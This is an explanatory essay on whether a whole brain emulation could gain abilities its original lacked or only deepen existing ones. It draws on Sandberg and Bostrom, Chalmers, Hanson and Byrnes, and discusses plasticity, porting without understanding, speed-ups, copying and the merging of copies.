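# Whether an Emulated Brain Could Gain New Abilities or Only Deepen the Ones It Has

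## What an emulation copies, and what it would mean to expand it

A whole brain emulation is a software model of a particular person's brain that reproduces its internal workings closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human brain. People who write about emulation tend to focus on what an operator could do with software that can't be done with living tissue. The operator could copy an emulation, pause it, run it faster than a biological brain and, at least in principle, change any number inside it.

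Suppose a forty-year-old historian writes superbly but has repeatedly failed to learn university mathematics. A copy of her brain would begin with her memories, her skill at writing and her trouble with mathematics. Given enough computing power, the copy might write ten books in the time she takes to write one. It is much less clear that anyone could enable it to do university mathematics, or find what to change among its billions of neurons.

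### How one would make the copy

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. At most synapses, it triggers the release of a chemical that makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. A single neuron has thousands of synapses, which differ in strength. A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses that connect them. A brain learns through changes in its synapses and neurons, known as plasticity. Existing synapses strengthen or weaken, new ones form, and old ones disappear.

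*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute after a workshop with neuroscientists and engineers, is still the usual starting point for the technology. It divides the job into scanning, interpreting and simulating. To scan a brain, technicians would freeze it or fix it chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice, destroying the brain in the process. Most workshop participants thought a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres would be enough. Software would then trace every neuron through the images, find the synapses, and estimate from their appearance and chemistry how each one behaves. Finally, a computer would run the resulting model with a simulated or robotic body attached, since people deprived of sensation and movement show mental deficits within days.

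No one yet knows how much detail the model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels, from block diagrams of mental functions down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll at the workshop, participants mostly chose levels between individual spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside small compartments of each neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that below some level the details stop mattering, and they concede that emulation fails if no such level exists.

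They also draw a line between emulation and simulation. Write $x(t)$ for the state of a brain at time $t$ and $I$ for its input. The next state is

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),$$

and what an observer sees is some output $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A simulation has to match $O$, by whatever means. An emulation has to have the same $f$, up to a relabelling of the states. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, where an emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not. The same goes for learning. A program that imitates the historian's essays is no guide to what a course in algebra would do to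 her. Only something with her $f$ could be that.

### Fast rules, slow rules and the frozen emulation

Two sorts of rule are packed into $f$, and they work at very different speeds. The fast ones govern firing. In about the simplest version that still produces spikes, each neuron $i$ keeps a running total $V_i$ of its recent input,

$$V_i(t+1) = a\,V_i(t) + \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j(t),$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ has just fired and 0 otherwise, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the synapse from $j$ to $i$, and $a$, a number between 0 and 1, makes old input leak away. When $V_i$ passes a threshold the neuron fires and the total resets. All of this happens in milliseconds.

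The slow rules change the strengths $w_{ij}$ themselves. The oldest proposal, which the psychologist Donald Hebb made in 1949, is that neurons which fire together become more strongly connected:

$$w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \eta\, s_i(t)\, s_j(t),$$

with $\eta$ a small learning rate. Set $\eta$ to zero and the result is a frozen emulation, one whose connections never change, so that it can act but cannot learn.

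Real plasticity is more complicated than Hebb's rule. In many synapses, the direction of the change depends on which neuron fired first, with a precision of under five milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom count about 200 chemical species involved in plasticity, though many may be redundant ways of doing a few core jobs. Lasting change also requires neurons to switch genes on and off over minutes to hours, and the small spines that carry many synapses can appear and vanish within hours to days. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom had no firm estimate of how complex a model synapse must be to reproduce all this. They also note that the equations above can separate firing from synaptic change only because they describe simple models. In realistic models, the same voltages and calcium levels drive both, so an engineer could not stop the synapses of a detailed emulation from changing just by setting one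 number to zero.

Sandberg and Bostrom expect a frozen copy to be "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", the condition of patients who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. The historian's frozen copy would keep what she had learned from her reading up to the day of the scan, and could probably discuss her last book. It might follow the opening lines of a proof, because the brain may hold a few items in mind as continuing activity, without altering any synapse. But it would lose the proof once its attention moved on, and it would begin the hundredth lecture knowing no more than when it began the first. Running it a thousand times faster, or running a thousand copies, would not help.

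So the question of whether an emulation could gain abilities makes sense only if somebody has already solved the slow rules. An engineer could in theory add the mathematics to a frozen copy by rewriting its connection strengths by hand. But she would have to know which of the hundreds of trillions of strengths to change, and the edited copy would still forget the next thing it read.

This is a large assumption. At best, a scan of dead tissue records connection strengths at one instant, not how they were changing. Recordings from living brains could show that, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that whole-brain recordings of single neurons, even in the smallest animals, last minutes to hours, while much of learning takes days or years. Their survey, the fullest there is, gives only what they call a glimpse of plasticity.

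### Skill, aptitude and reasoning power

"Ability" covers several things, and an emulation might have some without the others. One is learned skill, such as the historian's skill at reading seventeenth-century handwriting, which doesn't extend to integrating by parts. Another is the aptitude to learn a skill, which shows in how quickly and how far a person gets with a given amount of teaching. Two students who start a calculus course in September knowing none of it can differ greatly in skill by June. A third is general reasoning power, whatever a person uses to deal with unfamiliar problems of almost any kind.

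In the equations, a skill lies mostly in the strengths $w_{ij}$ that experience has set. An aptitude depends on both the slow rules and the existing wiring, since a brain learns new material by modifying that wiring. General reasoning power is harder to place. It may depend on how much a person can hold in mind, how well distant brain regions communicate, brain size, or something more complex.

Sandberg and Bostrom come close to the first of these distinctions in their success criteria for emulation. An emulation that meets their fourth criterion behaves like a human being in general and has the "full-range learning capacity" of the species. One that meets the fifth reproduces a particular person and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. These criteria are proposed tests for a technology, not evidence that brains store skill and aptitude in separate places. They also include learning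 capacity only as a property of the species, while the historian's difficulty with mathematics is an individual difference in learning. If the builders of her copy took its slow rules from an average of many brains, the copy could have all her memories and still learn better or worse than she does. It might even pass the course she failed, perhaps because of an accidental improvement, or perhaps just because it was not a very good copy.

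### Deepening and expansion

Deepening means getting better, faster or more productive at what the person can already do. The historian's copy could read a whole archive in a week of outside time, redraft a chapter forty times without getting bored, or run as a dozen colleagues who share her knowledge and methods. If she learns languages at a normal rate and the copy learns Portuguese to read another archive, that also counts as deepening. Portuguese is new to her, but she could have learned it by studying.

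Expansion means gaining an ability that the person lacked and would not have reached by ordinary study. A reasonable test would be to put the historian's copy through the mathematics course she could not master and then, some months later, give it unfamiliar problems to solve without software. The copy would also have to remain recognisably the historian, so replacing most of her brain with a mathematician's would not count as expansion, even though the result would be a working mathematician.

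The distinction between the two becomes less clear when study goes on for very long. If the copy fails at mathematics for two hundred subjective years and then understands it, it has gained an ability that the woman herself would never have reached within a lifetime of study, even though nobody has altered its brain. By the definition this counts as expansion, and it would be the easiest kind to achieve, if it happened.

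We don't know from the example why she fails. This report uses "roadblock" for whatever in a person's brain or history keeps them from learning a given field. Hers might be a bad teacher at thirteen and a shaky grasp of fractions ever since. It might also be a limit on how many symbols she can keep in mind, or a critical period that has ended, meaning a stretch of development in which a brain learns something easily that it later learns poorly. She might hope that more practice at what she does well would also improve what she does badly. Psychologists call this far transfer when the two fields are very different.

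If practice does not remove the roadblock, an operator could try a tweak, a deliberate change to the emulation's parameters or wiring rather than something it learns. Choosing a tweak by anything better than luck would require a structure-to-capability map, which is enough knowledge of how brain features produce abilities to predict what a change would do. The people who built the emulation would not need such a map, but they would need component knowledge, which is knowledge of how each neuron and synapse responds. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation would need rather little functional knowledge, which is knowledge of what a circuit computes and how its parts contribute to that, though it is disputed whether copying a brain would also provide this knowledge.

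A tweak could improve ability in one sense but not in another. A copy given only a finished skill in real analysis would pass that examination but be stuck at the start of the next course. If the tweak raised its aptitude instead, it would know no more than before until it had done the work. A general gain in reasoning power seems the most valuable, but it would also affect her history writing, and she might not write the same books.

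### How far emulation has come

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated from hardware trends alone that, if it is enough to model each neuron's electrical behaviour, human emulations should be possible before the middle of this century and emulations of small mammals ten or twenty years earlier. Their projections vary widely, with a million dollars buying enough processing power in 2033 on the supercomputer trend and in 2068 on the trend for ordinary computers.

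Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues found substantial progress in recording brain activity, mapping wiring and running models. The data rate of neural recordings had grown about a hundredfold. The cost of reconstructing one neuron had fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to around $100 in recent work on fish larvae. But complete connectomes exist only for very small animals. The largest human sample mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. No laboratory has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, spike by spike. Researchers have not yet solved how to infer what a neuron does from its structure, or the more basic question of which biological details an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work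 directly on emulation.

Computing power is no longer the obvious obstacle. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in China that ran a model with all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. The model did not emulate any particular person's brain, because the researchers extrapolated the wiring from a magnetic resonance scan far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Schons thinks any real emulation must include a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, accurate activity, and plasticity. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

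Forecasts have not moved much. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, estimated that full emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish were three to eight years away, and that a human emulation was a few decades away. One of its investigators co-wrote the 2025 report, so the two forecasts are hardly independent. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who works on wiring diagrams at MIT, says there is no scientific consensus on what would count as good enough.

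Much of the recent news concerns digital twins, a related idea with a looser meaning. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and his co-authors use the term for a model of one living person that is kept tied to that person's brain through repeated measurements. They argue that measurement, more than computing power, limits how faithful such a model can be. Such a twin could keep up with the historian without any slow rules of its own if it were corrected after each scan, but it would then acquire mathematics only if she did. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) describes a more ambitious twin that keeps the original's capacity to learn and adapt. Stanford researchers now plan to train a digital twin of the human brain on data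 they will collect over five years, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about its usefulness and feasibility.

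## Whether copying a brain would show how to improve it

Suppose the copy of the historian's brain runs, including its slow rules, and makes the same jokes and algebra mistakes as she does. Whether the builders who reproduced her brain also know anything that would let them improve it depends largely on how they built the copy.

### Better copies and better minds

The best-known doubt comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, asked whether human-level artificial intelligence, in which he includes brain emulations, would lead to something more intelligent than any human. He set out the case for thinking so in three steps:

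1. If people create human-level artificial intelligence, they will do it by an extendible method.
2. If they do it by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending it will yield a system more intelligent than any human.

He defines an extendible method as one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Steps 2 and 3 follow from this definition, so the argument depends on step 1. He thinks brain emulation and having children may not be extendible methods. Parents reliably produce human-level intelligence, but getting better at conceiving children would not necessarily make the children more intelligent. Likewise, past a certain point, emulating brains better does not produce more intelligent systems.

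The equations show why. Let $f$ be, as before, the rule that takes the historian's brain from one state to the next. Successive generations of scanners and software give approximations $f_1, f_2, \ldots$, and improving the method means shrinking the gap between $f_n$ and $f$. If $A$ measures some ability, such as solving algebra problems, then

$$f_n \to f \quad \text{and so} \quad A(f_n) \to A(f),$$

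provided that small errors in the rule make only small differences to the ability. $A(f)$ is her own score. Early copies would probably be worse at algebra than she is, and better scans would help them, but only until they were exactly as bad at it as the original. Somebody who designs a learning algorithm from scratch has no such target to converge on. Chalmers expects programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all to be extendible.

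He claims only that emulation needs some other method to supplement it, not that emulations are useless for the purpose. Emulated researchers on fast hardware, or in large groups, might find another way to reach greater intelligence. People might also modify emulated brains significantly, or study them and learn how cognition works.

Chalmers also asks about systems more intelligent than the most intelligent human, a much higher bar than the historian's goal of passing a course that many ordinary students pass. He mentions that a sceptic might place humans at a local maximum, with no easy path from systems like us to more intelligent ones. Even if that is true, it doesn't rule out a path from her brain to one more like those that can already do university mathematics. When a critic objected that no method is extendible without limit, Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that this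 step of the argument needs only a small, finite amount of extendibility. The historian would need only one modification that worked, but it's unclear whether the builders would know which one to make.

### Moving a program that nobody understands

A company can keep a forty-year-old payroll program running on a new computer by writing software that imitates the old processor, without knowing how the program calculates holiday pay. The economist Robin Hanson treats brains in much the same way. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future economy of brain emulations, or "ems". He assumes that engineers could copy ems and run them at many speeds, but that people would still understand so little about complex brains that ems "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks".

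Hanson's argument that porting would work starts with evolution. The brain's main job is to turn incoming signals into changes of state and outgoing signals, and evolution favoured brains that do this robustly. Hanson infers that the physical variables that carry signals are fairly well insulated from the far more numerous ones that don't. He points to artificial ears and eyes, which work because of that insulation. Brain cells are small and have limited complexity, so researchers should eventually understand how they encode, transform and transmit signals, though he allows up to a thousand years for this. Engineers can emulate any signal-processing system they understand. Since a brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do, emulating the cells would be enough to emulate the brain.

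All of this is knowledge about individual components. If the insulation is as good as Hanson thinks, the last step is a sound method for reproducing a brain. But it doesn't help with improving one, because an engineer could understand each cell completely and still not know what ten thousand of them achieve together.

Hanson (2016) defended the pessimistic half of his view on a mailing list in June 2016, in *Critical take on The Age of Em*. He asks readers to imagine receiving dozens of tangled financial programs from decades ago, all written for similar tasks. They have only the object code, which is the machine instructions without the source text that programmers wrote. Extracting one clean, generic financial program from them would be very hard, and he thinks anyone who wanted to design a generic brain would have to do the same with human brains. Even if the old programs all worked perfectly,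 their owner could run them many times without learning how to rewrite them.

"Limited" could still mean quite a few tweaks. Elsewhere in the book, Hanson supposes that a thousand useful ones might become available. He expects that once ems from a thousand scanned people compete for jobs, and employers have a thousand tweaks to choose from, almost all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware. This argument about wages would still work if the tweaks only deepened existing abilities, for example by making the historian's copy harder to bore. It doesn't rule out a tweak that would let the copy learn a subject the original could not.

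Sandberg and Bostrom rely on the same assumption when they expect emulation to require little knowledge of how the brain functions. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) is sceptical of emulation but sees how little such knowledge it would need as much of its appeal. Sandberg has put the chance of human emulation by 2064 at 50 per cent, while Mandelbaum thinks even the most optimistic people would give almost no chance that we will come close to fully understanding the brain by then.

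### Why knowing the parts may not be enough

Hanson has to assume that researchers can acquire component knowledge without functional knowledge, and that a copy built from component knowledge alone will run. Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, doubts both assumptions. He expects that anyone who gets an emulation working will have needed to learn what the brain's circuits do, and could use that functional knowledge to change the copy.

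Byrnes describes two routes that both start from a human connectome and as much other data as possible. He doubts the first, in which researchers measure living neurons and organoids (small clumps of neural tissue grown in a dish) until they can state how each neuron's output depends on its input. The finished program is an enormous list of entries such as "neuron 782384364 has these properties and connects to neuron 935783951 through this type of synapse". He favours the second, in which researchers work out how the brain does what it does, use that understanding to identify essential measurements missing from the scan, and go back to collect them. Their program looks like unusually complicated machine-learning software, with variables named "value function" and "prediction error vector". The historian's scan supplies the starting values for its learning algorithms.

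He would like it to be possible to copy a brain without understanding how it works. He worries about the dangers of advanced AI, and thinks a copy of a clever, kind person would be fairly safe if nobody could understand its workings and most changes simply broke it. He gives eight examples to explain why he doesn't expect to see such a copy.

One concerns the neurons that release the hormone oxytocin during breastfeeding, which sit in the supraoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus. While a baby suckles, all these neurons fire a burst together every few minutes, and each burst sends a pulse of oxytocin into the blood, which makes the breast release milk. No synapses or electrical junctions link the cells, so researchers had to find another explanation for how they fire together. Byrnes draws on a book by the neuroscientist Gareth Leng, whose group was among those working on the problem.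 Building an explanation took another twenty years after the experiments that defined the questions. In Leng's 2008 computer model, the cells release oxytocin and chemicals called endocannabinoids from their dendrites, the branches that the standard account treats as a neuron's inputs. The chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue to other cells instead of crossing a synapse.

A perfect connectome would show no synapses joining these cells, and the cells in an emulation built from it alone would presumably never burst in unison. Yet their function is simple to describe. They emit a pulse every few minutes while a baby suckles, and a programmer could write that directly. Understanding the components took decades, even though the cells are unusually easy to reach and the researchers knew exactly what behaviour they wanted to reproduce.

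Byrnes's example of taste aversion concerns the slow rules. An animal tries a new food, feels sick a few hours later, and afterwards avoids the food. The aversion does not form if the sickness comes within seconds or minutes, or after a few days. Byrnes cites a mechanism that Adaikkan and Rosenblum reported in 2015, in neurons of a region called the insular cortex. A new taste sets off two molecular processes, which start 15 to 30 minutes later. One unwinds after three hours and the other after eight. A signal of nausea that arrives in the meantime presumably interacts with them. Hebb's rule cannot express this, because it multiplies the activity of two neurons at the same moment. A rule that could would need an extra variable, for example

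$$w(t+1) = w(t) + \eta\, c(t)\, n(t),$$

where $w$ is the strength of a connection that leads from the taste to avoidance, $n$ is the nausea signal, and $c$ is a chemical trace that is zero at first and then positive for several hours.

A researcher who assumes that only the last few seconds matter will see such a neuron respond differently to identical inputs, and will not be able to tell from the recordings that $c$ explains the difference. It would matter little if the historian's copy could not learn to dislike oysters, but Byrnes suspects that similar effects operate in ordinary thought. It seems easier to recall and use a concept that one was thinking about three hours ago than one last used yesterday. A copy without that effect might be a worse student than the historian, for a reason unrelated to her own roadblock.

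Porting is also more appealing if brains build thousands of different circuits out of a few kinds of neuron, because describing the parts would then be much less work than describing the circuits. Byrnes thinks there may be about as many details to describe in the parts as there are circuits. The thalamus, for instance, contains synapses that join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its output through its dendrites. Many receptors set off chemical cascades that can alter almost anything about a cell, including its plasticity rules. He estimates that there are at most a few thousand distinct circuits, because only about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify the whole brain and the rest of the body. Both figures are guesses, but the gene count does put some limit on the number of circuits.

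The examples make a good case that component knowledge is harder to get than Hanson supposes, but they are weaker evidence that functional knowledge has to come first. The oxytocin researchers succeeded because they had a known behaviour to aim at and could keep revising their model until it reproduced that behaviour. The builders of an emulation would also have a target, the person being copied, but they would struggle to trace faults. If the historian's copy became confused after an hour, the mistake could be in any of thousands of places, and someone who didn't know what each circuit was for would have little idea where to look.

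### Fast thought and slow learning

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 written discussion among people interested in emulation, including Sandberg, contains the best argument on the component side. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse no further than across the gap of a synapse. Everything else that contributes must therefore be electrical, and in living tissue voltage differences exist only across membranes. So all the information processing in thought depends on membranes and synapses, and an emulator can ignore gene regulation and most of the rest of the cell. The participant who makes this argument still sees about a 70 per cent chance that the many different proteins in neurons' membranes would block the project.

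The argument covers only the fast rules. You can't tell from how quickly a neuron fires what will have changed its synapses by tomorrow, and the chemistry behind taste aversion runs for hours. Another participant raises a similar worry about glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which may affect plasticity. At best, then, the argument shows that someone could build a frozen emulation without functional knowledge. Porting therefore looks most plausible for a frozen emulation, which would help a historian least because she could not learn mathematics.

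### What the builders would understand

Hanson and Byrnes agree that nobody could usefully redesign a copy that nobody understands, but they disagree about whether such a copy could exist. If Byrnes is right, anyone with a working emulation would also know a good deal about how the brain works.

That knowledge might not help the historian. In the program that Byrnes imagines, the learning algorithms have sensible names, but the contents that a particular life has put into them remain "giant illegible databases of numbers". The builders would understand the machinery that people share. An engineer might find a labelled variable to adjust if her trouble with mathematics lies in that machinery, perhaps in how quickly some set of synapses changes. But if it lies in what she has and hasn't learned since she was thirteen, it is somewhere in the illegible numbers, and Byrnes's engineers would be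 hardly better placed to fix it than Hanson's. Byrnes's own examples of dangerous modification are also changes to the shared machinery. Someone might replace all the innate drives with a drive to maximise a share price, or train a new mind whose cortex has ten times as many neurons. The new mind might be brilliant at mathematics, but training it wouldn't improve the historian's.

### A few general principles

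Rafal Smigrodzki, arguing with Hanson on the mailing list, thinks engineers might not need to decipher the brain's structure at all. Programmers wrote the old financial software line by line, he points out, but a brain organises itself. A few principles, acting on generic tissue and local input, produce all the individual detail, including memories. The principles are orders of magnitude smaller than the structure they produce, so knowing them would be enough. He also thinks the brain is highly modular, since a brain-machine interface with a few hundred electrodes and some software can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and still move a limb.

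Hanson replied that statistical software also learns from data, and that decades-old statistical programs in object code would pose the same problem. He said nobody knows whether the brain works by a few principles alone or also needs masses of further detail. He said it is also unknown whether the brain's many parts share a common "language". He called the limb a single data point.

The gene count gives Smigrodzki some support, since it limits how many principles there can be. But even a short rule can be hard to improve. An engineer might know how a brain's synapses change from moment to moment without being able to foresee what a different rule would have produced after forty years of input. If she could foresee that, she could perhaps grow a new mind with a gift for mathematics. To help the historian, though, she would have to alter a brain that the existing rules have already shaped,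 and the principles alone would not tell her what was in it. The interface shows that engineers can replace something the brain already does, but it is not evidence about whether they could add something it has never done.

### Understanding that comes afterwards

Chalmers suggests that brute-force physical emulation might instead succeed without much theory, and that the theory could come later, once people can experiment easily on the emulation. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online forum thread, suggests that engineers could make any neuron fire at any moment, set how much transmitter it releases, and choose how many receptors it has. They could run anything from tens of thousands to billions of trials at little cost. The thread expresses fair confidence that this would soon reveal how structure relates to function, but less confidence that it would quickly lead to better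 designs. Schons similarly describes emulations as a "scientific discovery tool" for studying the computational solutions found in nature.

Hanson's old programs are a reason for caution, because their owners have always had this kind of access to them. Testing a change can also take a long time. An engineer can double a receptor and see within seconds which neurons respond, but to find out whether the change lets the copy learn mathematics, she has to put it through a mathematics course and then check that it can still write history. She could instead try changes on many copies and keep whatever works, but she might learn nothing about why those changes worked.

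Real projects would probably mix the two routes. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, predicts a long run of noisy, partial results, with some aspects of the brain worked out well before others. Where builders lack knowledge of either sort, they may use machine learning to adjust the unknown parts until the whole performs properly. The essay cites Lappalainen and colleagues and Cowley and colleagues, who each set the parameters of a 2024 fly model in roughly this way. It also quotes Zanichelli and colleagues, who think that single-cell recordings of human brain activity will probably never be possible, so human emulations would have large gaps to fill.

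The essay's imagined result is a copy that is just like a human over thirty seconds but slowly becomes less so, because the parts that do its learning are not human. Such a copy of the historian might even pass the mathematics course. Its builders would then have to decide whether she had gained an ability or they had given her memories to a different learner.

### Findings that would favour each view

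Hanson's view would be much better supported if someone emulated a small animal using only measurements of its parts, with no account of what its circuits do, and the emulation then learned as the animal does. One participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* suggests testing whether an emulated worm remembers foraging patterns that the living worm learned before the scan. That would be a good test of stored skill, but testing the slow rules would also require checking whether the emulation learns new patterns at the same pace as the worm.

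Byrnes's view would gain support if such models kept failing until someone worked out what a circuit was for, and only then saw which measurement was missing. He cites the roundworm *C. elegans*, which nobody has fully reproduced in simulation even though it has only 302 neurons, but he admits he doesn't know the details. Organoids might offer a quicker test. Researchers could record an organoid's activity, slice and scan it, and see whether a simulation built from the scan produces the same activity. Because an organoid has no function to perform, success would show only that they understood the components. One participant in the discussion fears that researchers could end up endlessly adjusting parameters, with a very good fit hiding a bad model.

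Smigrodzki's argument depends on finding a compact set of rules that grows a realistic brain from an immature one and lets researchers predict how changing a rule would alter what the adult can learn. Researchers would also have evidence of the later understanding Chalmers describes if they could predict how a change would affect a living animal by testing it on an emulated one.

The historian would find a narrower result than any of these most telling. Researchers would take an emulation of an adult animal that cannot learn some task, predict which change would let it learn the task, and make that change. The emulated animal would then learn the task and still know everything it knew before.

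## What more speed, time and copies would add

Builders who understood nothing about the historian's circuits could still run her copy faster, run a thousand copies, or stop the copy and restart it from a saved file. These are ordinary software operations, and they don't change the rule $f$.

### Speed

An emulation that runs $s$ times as fast as a living brain gets through $Y$ subjective years in $Y/s$ years of outside time. At 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson expects to be typical for working emulations, ten subjective years pass in about 3.65 days, and a four-year degree takes about a day and a half.

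Doubling an emulation's speed takes about twice the computing power but about the same memory, according to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*. Hanson thinks cost is probably proportional to speed from a millionth of human speed to at least a million times human speed. So ten subjective years need roughly the same amount of computation whether they take four days or a decade to run, though the faster run needs far more hardware at once, for far less time.

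Running a copy faster does not improve its mind. Given the same experiences, after ten subjective years it reaches the same state it would have reached at normal speed. If it would have failed algebra at normal speed, it still fails, only sooner. Speed alone may be enough for some purposes. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* debates a plan to run uploaded AI safety researchers faster instead of trying to make them more productive.

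In practice the experiences would differ, because the outside world would seem very slow. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern discusses this in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, using the example of a room in a Japanese cartoon where a year passes for every day outside. A scholar who shut herself in the room with her books would gain surprisingly little. She would age as usual, she couldn't send for a missing document, and with no colleagues to object she could waste months on a mistake. Gwern thinks an emulation would avoid most of these problems, because it doesn't age and can stay in touch with the world, if slowly. At 365 times human speed, a web page that loads in one second would seem to take more than six minutes. At 1,000 times, an hour's lesson from a living tutor would last about six weeks for the historian's copy, unless the operator slowed the copy down. An emulated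 tutor running at the same speed would be more practical. Hanson estimates that, because of signal delays, the two would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality.

Amdahl's law puts a number on the waiting. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, gives it for programs that engineers split across many processors, and Gwern applies the same reasoning to work in general. If a fraction $p$ of a job can run $n$ times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

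$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}.$$

Suppose reading, thinking and writing take up four fifths of the time the historian spends on a book, and waiting for archives and living people takes up the rest. At 1,000 times human speed she would finish books about five times as fast, and further speed would hardly help. Studying mathematics involves much less waiting. If 99 per cent of the course can run at full speed, the copy finishes it about 91 times as fast. So speed may help her more with mathematics, which she can't do, than with history.

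### Train one, then copy it

A copy keeps everything its original had learned by the moment of copying. If twelve copies need Portuguese and it takes 1,000 hours to learn, teaching them separately takes 12,000 hours in total, while teaching one and then duplicating it takes only 1,000. If an operator makes a million copies of an emulation that trained for ten years, the training averages about five minutes per copy.

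Hanson adds that employers would want workers who vary little in productivity but trainees who vary a lot, because they can duplicate the best trainee and ignore the others. Suppose each copy of the historian that takes the mathematics course has a 1 per cent chance of passing, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of $m$ copies passes is $1 - 0.99^m$, which is about 95 per cent for 300 copies. A second examination would weed out any that had passed by guessing. But the copies all start with the same brain, so whatever stops one will probably stop most of them, and if the true chance of passing is zero, making more copies will not help.

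Varying the teaching might help more than repeating it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines giving thousands or millions of copies different kinds of instruction and using the best performers as the template for the next round. If the historian's roadblock began with a bad teacher at thirteen, this search might find a course that gets round it. Whether that would be expansion is debatable. The copy would gain an ability that the woman had failed to acquire, but she could probably take the same course once it was found, in which case her trouble would have been with the teaching.

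### Starting again from a saved state

People work much better at some times than at others. Shulman suggests recording an emulation's state regularly, finding the moment when it was most productive, then starting a copy from that moment for each short task and deleting the copy when the task is done. He thinks this might raise productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour, provided the emulations don't mind being deleted. Hanson estimates a saving of a factor of two or three for copies that last no longer than a working day.

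Little of that saving comes from skipping short breaks. *Book Review*, the blog Slate Star Codex's discussion of Hanson's book, quotes his figures for mental fatigue, in which performance falls by about 0.1 per cent per minute of work and recovers by about 1 per cent per minute of rest. Six minutes of rest would therefore make up for an hour's work. The larger gain must come from no longer needing time for sleep, evenings and holidays. In one of the review's examples, a surgeon's copy could sleep properly once and then start every shift from that same rested state.

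The drawback is that the surgeon would never learn from the operations. A copy that restarts every hour is much like a frozen emulation, even though its synapses change normally during the hour. Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot once the copy has learned what the job requires. The historian's copy could spend a month learning to read a difficult seventeenth-century hand, and duplicates made from a rested snapshot at that point could then transcribe ten thousand letters. All of this only deepens abilities the emulation already has. A mathematics course offers fewer places to restart because each lecture depends on the one before, so the operator has to keep each state in which the copy has learned something, even if the copy is tired.

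Saved states also begin on the day of the scan. If the historian's trouble started at thirteen, no file holds her at twelve.

### Why copies can't pool what they learn

It would be convenient if one copy could study algebra while another studied physics, and the operator could then combine them. Let $w_0$ stand for the synaptic strengths they started with, and $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ for the changes that each has made since. The obvious merger is

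$$w = w_0 + \Delta_A + \Delta_B.$$

This might work if the two sets of changes never affected the same neurons. But brains spread their memories over many synapses, so the changes will overlap, and neurons do not respond to them in proportion. For example, a neuron might fire when its input reaches 1, and a certain pattern might originally give it 0.8. Each copy's studies happen to strengthen a different synapse, adding 0.15 to the total. The neuron then receives 0.95 in either copy and does not fire, but in the merged brain it receives 1.1 and fires, a response that neither copy learned. Millions of such errors could damage the knowledge of both subjects, along with much that the historian knew before. Each copy may also have grown synapses that the other lacks, or lost old ones that the other still relies on.

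Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, are more hopeful about joining minds than most writers, and they propose combining synaptic changes. But in their scheme, several streams of thought constantly share one set of connections, so each stream keeps adjusting to what the others learn. Two copies that have spent five years apart have had no chance to adjust to each other. They also note that areas of the cortex have to learn what signals from other areas mean. They expect a brain to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to integrate with an artificial extension, and they say nobody yet knows what kind of merger would leave a mind sane. Moving a single skill between minds, if skills can be separated, is a different project from merging whole minds.

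Twelve copies with twelve doctorates would still have to explain things to one another if they couldn't merge. A single copy would have to earn all twelve in turn for one mind to have them. Gwern gives nearly this example, noting that a person can't spend her best decades on 12 PhDs but an emulation that doesn't age could. At five years each, they would take sixty subjective years, or 22 days at 1,000 times human speed. Any one of those degrees would only deepen an existing ability if the historian could have earned it herself. The combination is harder to classify. Sotala and Valpola observe that some connections between economics and physics are visible only to somebody who knows both subjects deeply. No ordinary lifetime is long enough to learn twelve subjects that well.

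### What another century of practice buys

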